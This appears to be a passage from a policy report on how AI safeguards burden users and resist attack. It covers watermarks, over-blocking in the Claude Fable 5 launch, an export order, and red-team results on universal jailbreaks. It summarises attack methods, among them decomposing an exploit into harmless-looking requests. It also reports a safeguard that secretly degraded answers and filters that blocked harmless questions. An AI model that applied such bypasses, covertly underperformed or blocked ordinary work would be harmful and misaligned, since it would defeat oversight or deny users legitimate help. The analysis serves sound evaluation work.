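Marking places a much smaller burden on users than the controls in earlier sections. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed and no extra tokens to pay for. Its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing. Google DeepMind's evidence is stronger because it comes from real users. The company watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between those answers and unwatermarked ones.

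Critics have argued that a method that influences word choice must make writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the 200-token limit, roughly 150 words, with the major providers (exchange summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The simplified example supports this reply, since the words keep their original probabilities and only the source of randomness changes.

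The marks don't have to identify anybody. Anthropic's watermark and credentials contain no information about the user, and under the Commission's guidelines, providers shouldn't process information about a creator to mark content. Checking for a watermark can be more intrusive, because a person may have to upload a private document. The code requires the provider to delete the document immediately after the check.

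The more likely harm to users is that somebody misreads the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. The risk is small for proofreading because only the few words Claude changes carry the watermark. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries it, even though the Commission's guidelines exempt translations from marking. A detector can't show that a person wrote the original, so an employer or teacher who treats a positive result as proof of AI authorship would be wrong about a translated essay even if the detector worked perfectly.

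Anthropic can't yet limit its watermark to Europe, so it affects users everywhere. Most users can't check a text for the watermark themselves, because the detector is in private preview and open only to regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses.

### What labels do to readers' trust

Readers see a machine-readable mark only when a platform or detector turns it into a label. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labeled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A newspaper that uses AI for an accurate summary might therefore lose some readers' trust by labeling it.

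Labels seem to do less against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Nearly all of those who saw a label identifying who or what wrote it believed the label, but the argument changed their views about as much as it changed the views of people who saw no label. Readers can learn from a label where a message came from, but the label probably won't protect them from a misleading argument.

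## What over-blocking costs users and how companies reduce it

A watermark hardly affects a chatbot's user, but a filter or age check that makes a mistake can stop them from doing their work. Over-blocking is the total loss to lawful users from such mistakes, including refusals, weaker answers, demands for identification, and time spent rewording innocent questions. No single number measures all these losses, and a company can make the same product look strict or lenient by choosing what to count.

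### How companies measure over-blocking

Companies most readily publish the share of live traffic that a control interrupts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's new safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards acted correctly, so it isn't a false positive rate.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic in an earlier test, but that figure can't be compared directly with 5% of sessions, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 50 exchanges and the blocks fell at random, blocking 0.1% of exchanges would interrupt about 5% of sessions.

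An average also doesn't show which users are affected most, because wrongful blocks cluster by subject, as described earlier. A biologist might run into them every day and a novelist almost never.

A company can instead test its product on harmless requests that look harmful. Every block is then a known mistake, and the company can repeat the test on each new version. But the test may miss the part of the product that does the blocking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and political bias. In the same week, users found that basic biology questions set off the safeguards. The low rates describe the model's own responses, whereas separate classifiers blocked the biology questions.

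Samples of real conversations are more realistic. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic took security-related conversations people had with two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The result depends on the AI model's judgement of which conversations were defensive, and the sample leaves out anyone who had already stopped asking Claude about security. A low block rate can also come from a weak classifier. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the requests that Anthropic wanted to block.

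Appeals reveal specific mistakes, but most people don't appeal. If 5,000 users run into a wrongful block and 1% of them appeal, the company hears from 50. Abandoned sessions, in which the user leaves soon after a block, include people who never complain. But some of those users had finished anyway, so the company has to compare these sessions with similar ones that had no block. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 include no figures for appeals or abandoned sessions.

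Even a published improvement can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* credits the new security safeguards with 60% fewer false positives, then tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Those are different measures, since some interventions are correct. Part of the drop also comes from Anthropic changing its rules to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks is also ambiguous. In August Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A customer can compare two versions by asking how many requests each one blocks from the same fixed set of harmless requests.

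### Claude Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic began selling Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations, mainly ones that defend important software. Because Fable 5 was available to everyone, Anthropic gave it classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

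Anthropic knew the classifiers were too broad, especially for biology. It later said that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Users noticed at once. Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of offensive security research, told SC Media that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist reported that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that the question "What are mitochondria" was rerouted to Opus 4.8, and a disease researcher set off the biology classifier in Claude Code by typing "Hello". Claude Code can send project files along with a message, so the greeting itself may not have triggered the classifier. These reports show that the safeguards blocked some harmless requests, but they don't measure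 how often this happened.

Fable 5 also had a safeguard, invisible to users, for requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by designing the chips or building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would answer these requests less well itself instead of handing them to another model. The methods included changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it wrote, and switching in slightly retrained parts.

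thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduced Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible. But if those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of it would have been affected. AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but for them the safeguard was hardly a rare event.

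Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests about model development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as other flagged requests did.

### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The order also covered "deemed exports", meaning giving a foreign national access inside the United States. It applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too.

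The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The fullest public account of the government's concern therefore comes from Anthropic, an interested party. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had described only verbally a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

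Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address or a billing address suggests where somebody is, but it wouldn't show that a French engineer working in Chicago is a foreign national. California's chatbot law similarly lets companies treat every user as a child until they know otherwise.

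Users lost both models for about two and a half weeks, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Subscribers also lost most of a promotion that was to include Fable 5 in their plans until 22 June. When the model returned, plans included it for another week, at up to half of the usual weekly limits.

Members of Congress questioned the order's legal basis and procedure. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, said the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export control powers. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

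Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A company with these controls could comply with a similar order without shutting out its domestic customers. But it would have to collect passports or similar documents from all its users beforehand, to prepare for an order that may never come. That seems hard to justify for a general chatbot, and much easier for a small programme whose members already have to identify themselves.

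### What changed when Fable 5 returned

The government eased the controls on Mythos 5 first. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

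By then Anthropic had published more about the incident. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models. Several could find the vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

Anthropic nevertheless trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique but produces more false positives in routine coding. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

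After the return, Anthropic published a list that sorts security requests into four groups. The last column of the table shows what it changed for Fable 5.1.

| Group | Examples | Fable 5 in July | Fable 5.1 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, stealing data | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction | Allow the search for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs |
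| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, questions about old vulnerabilities | Allow, with some mistaken blocks | Allow, with fewer mistaken blocks |

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it didn't intend the classifier to block that use. A consultant who has a client's written permission to break into its network is doing lawful work, but under this definition, blocking that work is not a false positive. The company's false positive rate could therefore fall to zero while the consultant still couldn't use the product.

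The table also suggests that over-blocking made the June crisis worse. Anthropic had set such a large safety margin that using a trick to get a probably harmless request answered counted as bypassing the safeguards. If Fable 5 had openly helped people find simple flaws in their own code, most of what the Amazon researchers reported would have been normal use. Anthropic first responded by blocking more such requests. Two months later it allowed much of this work, but not writing exploits.

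### Why outside benchmarks are hard to read

Fallback makes it hard to measure the model a customer is paying for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have measured only Opus 4.8.

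After Fable 5 returned, a claim circulated that it had become about 10 points worse. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* took the figure from the website Geeky Gadgets, which had cited "Apex Sway" benchmarks. The figure is third-hand, and AInauten doesn't say how much of the drop was due to fallback.

That share could vary widely with the test's design. Suppose Fable 5 scores 80 on a set of tasks and Opus 4.8 scores 60. If Opus 4.8 takes over whenever a classifier blocks a task, half the tasks would have to be blocked to lower the score by 10 points. If blocked tasks score zero, one in eight would be enough. The second design is quite possible, because developers who use Anthropic's main programming interface get no fallback unless they set it up.

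Anthropic's own comparison is more informative because it tests the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The gap of about five points is a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards lower scores on those tasks. Some of it may be chance, since scores on a related science test had a standard error of around four points.

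### Partial answers

A chatbot can give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing the whole request. If a user asks for the full text of a pop song, the study-help chatbot could summarise the song and discuss its chorus. OpenAI has trained its models to respond this way since GPT-5 and calls the results "safe completions".

Fable 5.1's rule on vulnerabilities works on the same principle. The model will find a flaw in source code and help repair it, but won't write an attack that exploits it. Anthropic credits this change with part of the 60% drop in interventions. That is reasonable evidence that partial help reduces over-blocking, though the figure doesn't separate the new rule's effect from the better classifier's.

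The weakness of partial answers is that people can combine them. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told the model the overall aim. Four of these sessions eventually produced an exploit, but in each, a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, in which case Fable 5.1's partial answers added little. This argument holds only while those answers are no better than what other models provide.

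A partial answer also has to state what it leaves out. Otherwise a student may mistake two verses for the whole song, and a programmer may assume a security review was complete.

### Fallback to another model

Falling back to Opus 4.8 does almost no harm to a student whose question about mitochondria is wrongly blocked, because Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. A refusal would have left the student without an answer. Users lose more on harder tasks. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its classifiers consistently sent those tasks to Opus 4.8. A security team therefore gets the older model's ability on such tasks, no matter how much better the new model is.

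Anthropic's apps automatically fall back to another model, but its main developer interface by default returns a refusal and the category of reason for it. The seller of the study-help chatbot would have to turn on fallback or build it. Otherwise, the student would get an error message. In one of Anthropic's own tests of computer use, when the safeguards intervened, the task ended with a score of zero.

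Fallback suits risks that depend on how capable the model is. A weaker model gives a would-be attacker less help, so its answer can be acceptable where the stronger model's would not be. Most of the legal duties in earlier sections don't depend on capability. A weaker image generator that produces a sexual picture of a real person causes the same kind of harm, and passing the request to it would not help satisfy the EU's ban. For these duties, the second model has to be more restricted, whether or not it is weaker.

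### Visible notices and the case for hiding them

Users who are notified of a block can rephrase the question, try another product or complain. Anthropic's developer interface gives the reason for a block as a fixed category that software can read, so a company that builds on the model can count its blocks and see which subjects cause them.

The argument for hiding a control is that attackers can learn from a visible block that an attempt failed, then vary the wording until one succeeds. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards must therefore be robust, which takes time, whereas invisible ones can be "targeted more narrowly" and produce very few false positives. To make a visible control withstand probing, a company has to block many innocent requests that resemble the forbidden ones. When Anthropic made the model-development safeguard visible, it warned that users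 might see more false positives as a result.

Hiding a control may well reduce the number of innocent people it affects, but it does more harm to each of them. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, so they can't rephrase the question or appeal. They may spend days looking for a fault in their own code or publish a wrong result. Hidden controls also harm people whose answers are never weakened, because anyone working near the forbidden subject has reason to doubt every poor answer. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

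Secrecy is also an unreliable protection, because a well-funded AI developer could test the model on tasks with known solutions and notice that it performed worse on some subjects. People without the time or money to check are the most likely to be fooled.

Visible controls can still be hard to break. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker could see when the safeguards blocked it, go back and try again, and make up to 400 calls to the model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5, although its safeguards block less. Anthropic ran the test itself and only for cybersecurity, but the result suggests that a company can reduce over-blocking while keeping its controls visible.

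The sensible compromise is to tell users that a control changed their answer and roughly why, without revealing the classifier's score or the phrase that triggered it. Users don't need those details, which would help an attacker most. A company can also secretly monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations, as long as the monitoring doesn't alter the answers.

### Verified access for professionals

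A classifier can't distinguish a security consultant from a thief who types the same words, so some lawful work will remain blocked until the company knows who is asking. Anthropic has a programme that gives security professionals versions of its models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and a similar one for life scientists.

The order in which the models returned in June is good evidence for the method. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back for selected organisations four days before the government released Fable 5, because officials could name who would use it. Governments may come to prefer this arrangement for new models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

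The programmes have been slow to reach the people who need them. At the launch in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. When it announced support for scientists almost three months later, it had enrolled only its first participants, and other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use the Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. A laboratory in Nairobi or a self-employed security tester may do the same work as a large American company but wait much longer for permission.

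Verification also makes accounts worth stealing and gives the company power over who may do certain research. Verification has to take place outside the conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, so typing "I have the client's permission" should not unlock anything.

### Settings for business customers

Safeguards can burden a business even when they never block a request. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks that span many conversations and to find false positives. Many banks, law firms and health companies found this hard to accept because strict rules govern who may see their data.

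Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement, developed with more than 100 companies. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

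This removes a real obstacle, but it doesn't reduce wrongful blocks, because none of the settings changes how the model behaves. A bank security team's penetration tests would still go to a weaker model. The arrangement also relies on customers to investigate themselves. That works well when a criminal has stolen an employee's password, since the bank wants to catch the thief, but badly when the customer is misusing the model.

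The system was due to roll out in stages from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention. Anthropic argues that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so it has accepted a weaker defence for these customers.

### Appeals

An appeal is the only one of these remedies that lets a user correct a particular mistake. Appeals work best against decisions with lasting effects. An adult whom ChatGPT has placed in the version for teenagers can prove their age once and keep the full version, though they must submit a selfie or an identity document. An appeal is less useful when a single question is blocked, such as what a prion is, because the user will have found the answer elsewhere long before a reviewer replies.

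Appeals against single blocked requests are therefore most useful for correcting the classifier. A button on the notice could send the request to a reviewer, and the company could add confirmed mistakes to its training data and tests. Anthropic has built more for the opposite error, where safeguards fail to block something they should. It runs a programme for security researchers to submit ways round Fable 5's safeguards, and has promised to monitor the main channels for such reports round the clock. Its July announcement gives an email address for comments on the safeguards themselves.

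An appeal also requires someone to read the conversation, which may contain confidential information about a patient or client. If the company keeps no records, the user has to supply the conversation again. Attackers can appeal too, and a reviewer who sees only one harmless-looking request may approve part of a larger attack. After a successful appeal, the company should test any change in how the classifier treats that kind of request against known attacks before adopting it, which makes the remedy even slower.

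## How controls hold up against people who try to get round them

Blocking some lawful requests is worthwhile only if the control also stops people trying to break the rule, and some of them will try hard. A customer of a photo app may spend an evening looking for a way to make a classmate look naked in a picture. A teenager may keep pressing the study-help chatbot until it discusses methods of self-harm. Companies test how long a control lasts by red teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat it.

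### What a fair test needs

Before attacking a control, a tester has to define the forbidden outcome precisely enough for two people to agree on whether an answer contains it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of leading models in July. They assembled 360 requests for help with weapons or hacking. Half had to be harmful whatever motive the user gave, and two specialists rated each of these. A company can define a breach of the EU's ban on sexual images almost as precisely, because the law lists what the picture must show. It is much harder to define a breach involving flattery, a term New York's law leaves undefined.

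The attackers should also adapt to the defence. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques, plus 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations met this standard, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's, so a company could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

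Even the red-teamer had to choose every attack in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. Timm and colleagues left such adaptive attacks for a later version because they cost much more to run. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

A report that testers failed to break a control is useful only if it records how hard they tried. It should give the hours worked, the money spent, the testers' skill, the number of attempts and which controls were switched on. FAR.AI measures effort in dollars, and with its toolkit it cost about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if any exists, would cost more than $14,000. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),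 these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

If 1,000 random attempts turn up no working combination, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them might work.

The tester also has to check that the output was harmful, because a model can appear to comply and then write something useless. Timm and colleagues used software to score the answers and compared its scores with people's on 600 of them. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed 33%. If those misses were random, an attack that worked every time in biology would score only 67% and fall short of the 75% standard. They probably weren't random, since the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.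 Still, the high miss rate means that finding none in biology for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

The people who checked the software were not weapons specialists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but didn't verify that it was correct. Some legal duties are easier to check. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a naked person.

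### Why a fixed list of old attacks overstates protection

A cheaper test replays a fixed list of old attacks. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* describes one with 995 items, taken from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Researchers have since run it on 81 models. Stanford marks it as saturated, which normally means most models score too well for the test to tell them apart. Stanford also marks its AIMS *SimpleSafetyTests*, a list of 100 blunt requests on subjects including self-harm, as saturated. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, with 1,000 prompts, went out of use in January 2025.

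A company may score well on a list of published attacks only because it has blocked those particular prompts. Companies block the exact wording of an attack once it circulates, so Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks, as real attackers can, instead of copying them.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a chatbot resists 92% of the attacks on a list and the company treats this as a pass. Somebody who tries 20 attacks, each with an independent 8% chance of success, has about an 81% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but attackers also drop what fails and share what works, which could raise it.

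The choice of attacks also affects more elaborate tests. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a case study of how this choice can make tests of monitoring software misleading. A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, but companies shouldn't report the score in a compliance file as the share of attackers the product stops.

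### The latest tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening of genetic material when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier models had behaved better under the same conditions. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every request in that test.

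Versions with all the production safeguards refused every request, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. This is good evidence for using two controls that fail for different reasons, but weaker evidence that they would stop determined attackers, because refusing the requests in a benchmark is easier than resisting people who change their approach.

In a related problem, a newer OpenAI model had apparently become easier to trick. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

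The UK AI Security Institute's newest results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, measure what the models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show how well those safeguards hold up. The institute's earlier tests of OpenAI's models did cover safeguards, and comparing them with FAR.AI's tests is instructive.

| Model | Tester | Subject | Attack effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
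|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute, before launch | Hacking | Hours, for some of them | Yes, in every round |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and hacking | 1,500 prepared attacks | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and hacking | 1,500 prepared attacks | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, June and July 2026 | Weapons and hacking | 1,500 prepared attacks | 249 |
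| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Weapons and hacking | 1,500 prepared attacks | 448 |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, spring 2026 | Hacking | Six hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | FAR.AI, June and July 2026 | Weapons and hacking | 1,500 prepared attacks | None |

The institute's GPT-5.6 results come from OpenAI's system card, as summarised by the security company Penligent. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which also reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

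The institute and FAR.AI reached opposite results on the same models. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute reported its attacks, which may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the institute expected further red teaming to find similar attacks on GPT-5.6. Specialists who can study a particular defence and adapt to it find weaknesses that a prepared set of attacks misses. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, a kind of attack that FAR.AI left out.

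FAR.AI's "none" therefore means only that a model withstands common attacks, and two of the four leading companies' models did not.

### How much protection varies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of testing more than 30 leading systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

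Some controls have become much harder to get round. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to get round the later one's controls. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not create a risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

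That comparison covers two systems and one subject, and the gains don't extend to every other subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, describes a single model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A buyer who read only the biology result would overestimate the time needed to break the model on those other subjects by a factor of about 30.

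The institute found that a model's capability is only weakly related to how well it resists attack. It compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes robustness mainly to the effort and money that companies put into defences. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, but FAR.AI's results are consistent with it, since all four companies FAR.AI tested have highly capable models.

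### Models that anyone can download

Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lose most of their control over the model. According to the institute, people can cheaply remove the refusals it learned in training and switch off any classifiers around it. The developer can't fix copies that others already have. The institute's experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, though they broke some hosted models at least as quickly.

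*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), found widespread vulnerabilities in all eight open-weight models it tested. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, warns that open-weight models often lack the protection needed to prevent abuse after someone modifies them.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better, because users can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. The institute says the evidence for this is early, and it is unsure how precisely the method can remove harmful knowledge. The method seems better suited to limiting knowledge about weapons than to meeting most legal duties. For example, an image generator that has learned what bodies and faces look like can probably combine them into abusive images, even if its training data contained none.

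The EU's ban on sexual images covers output that is reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer could argue that removing a model's refusals is a significant modification, and a regulator could answer that it is too easy and well documented to count as one. If the developer wins, the duty may still apply to the company that modified the model and released it under its own name. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point proposes another option, which is to regulate the companies that run downloaded models for paying customers. These companies control the servers, so they can add classifiers, but they can't control a copy on somebody's own computer.

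### Tests of the subjects that laws cover

Companies have put the most work into preventing biological and cyber misuse, where they fear the worst consequences. Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images, self-harm, minors and manipulative chatbots. The institute notes that some controls, such as an extra monitoring model, may cover only one kind of request. A seven-hour result in biology is therefore no evidence that a company meets a duty to protect teenagers.

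*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that image generators did relatively well in regulated categories of visual content but remained brittle when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous. Grok was similarly brittle when journalists tested it. The best explanation is probably that companies have filtered obvious requests for years but have done less to withstand persistent users.

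Text models are similarly uneven. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) turned written policies into test prompts in ten subjects. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but did consistently badly on privacy, which the law has regulated for decades. Overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. These models are now old, and the scores give little indication of how much work an attacker would need to do.

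Newer tests have begun to fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that covers self-harm and child safety alongside weapons. It includes adversarial requests and gives credit for answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index doesn't yet cover non-consensual sexual images or sycophancy, which the EU and New York have just banned. It also combines the subjects into one score, which can hide a weakness in any of them.

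*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports the results of KORA's dedicated child safety test. KORA also plans to assess whole products, which would be closer to what the state laws regulate. OpenAI published its first evaluations specifically for users under 18 in August 2026, the month it launched ChatGPT for Teens. By October it was also testing mental health responses with simulated adversarial users, according to its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's evaluations followed legal and public pressure, which suggests that such pressure affects what companies invest in.

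These subjects also need a different measure of success. Universal jailbreaks matter for weapons because an attacker needs answers to many questions, but a person who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one success. An attack that worked on 20% of requests would not count as universal in FAR.AI's test, yet five tries would give about a two-in-three chance of producing the picture. For self-harm, the person getting round the control is often the one it should protect, so the testers should be ordinary, persistent users in long conversations rather than experts who spend seven hours on an attack.

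### When an imperfect control can still meet the duty

If experts can break every system they test, a company can meet a duty never to fail only by removing the feature. Most laws don't go that far, but the legal consequences of a successful attack differ considerably depending on the law's wording.

| Standard | Example | Likely position after one successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | New York's ban on features that flatter minors "at any point" | A violation on the wording, however good the safeguards |
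| Reliable prevention | EU ban on sexual images | No automatic breach; the strength of the safeguards and the response to known misuse decide it |
| Reasonable measures | California's duty to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children | Depends on how predictable the attack was and what it would have cost to stop |
| Technical feasibility | EU duty to make marks on AI content robust | No breach if no available method would have survived, as may be true of skilled watermark removal |
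| Deadline | US duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | The method of making the image is irrelevant; the platform must remove it on time |

New York's wording is the hardest to justify technically. A company could be in breach if a fifteen-year-old spends an hour coaxing a compliment out of its chatbot, because the clause makes no exception for users who provoke the output. The attorney general will presumably pursue products that flatter by default before ones that testers had to trick, which would be sensible, but a company can't rely on that discretion as a defence.

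When the law requires "reasonable" controls, records of how much effort it took to defeat a control become legal evidence. A company has a fair argument that it did enough if it can show that independent experts needed a week to defeat its control. If they needed only ten minutes, the company would have to explain why it hadn't found the attack itself. It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the attack. FAR.AI found that some of its successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, and a company would struggle to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable.

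The recital to the EU's ban uses "state of the art" as its measure. This is a comparison with what others have achieved, so tests across companies are directly relevant. FAR.AI has written a minimum standard in similar terms, calling for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that prevent known or easily discovered jailbreaks from working reliably. The standard has no legal force and covers only weapons and hacking, but its reasoning would also apply to sexual images. If several competitors already use publicly described methods to block an attack, a company that doesn't block it can hardly claim that nobody knew how.

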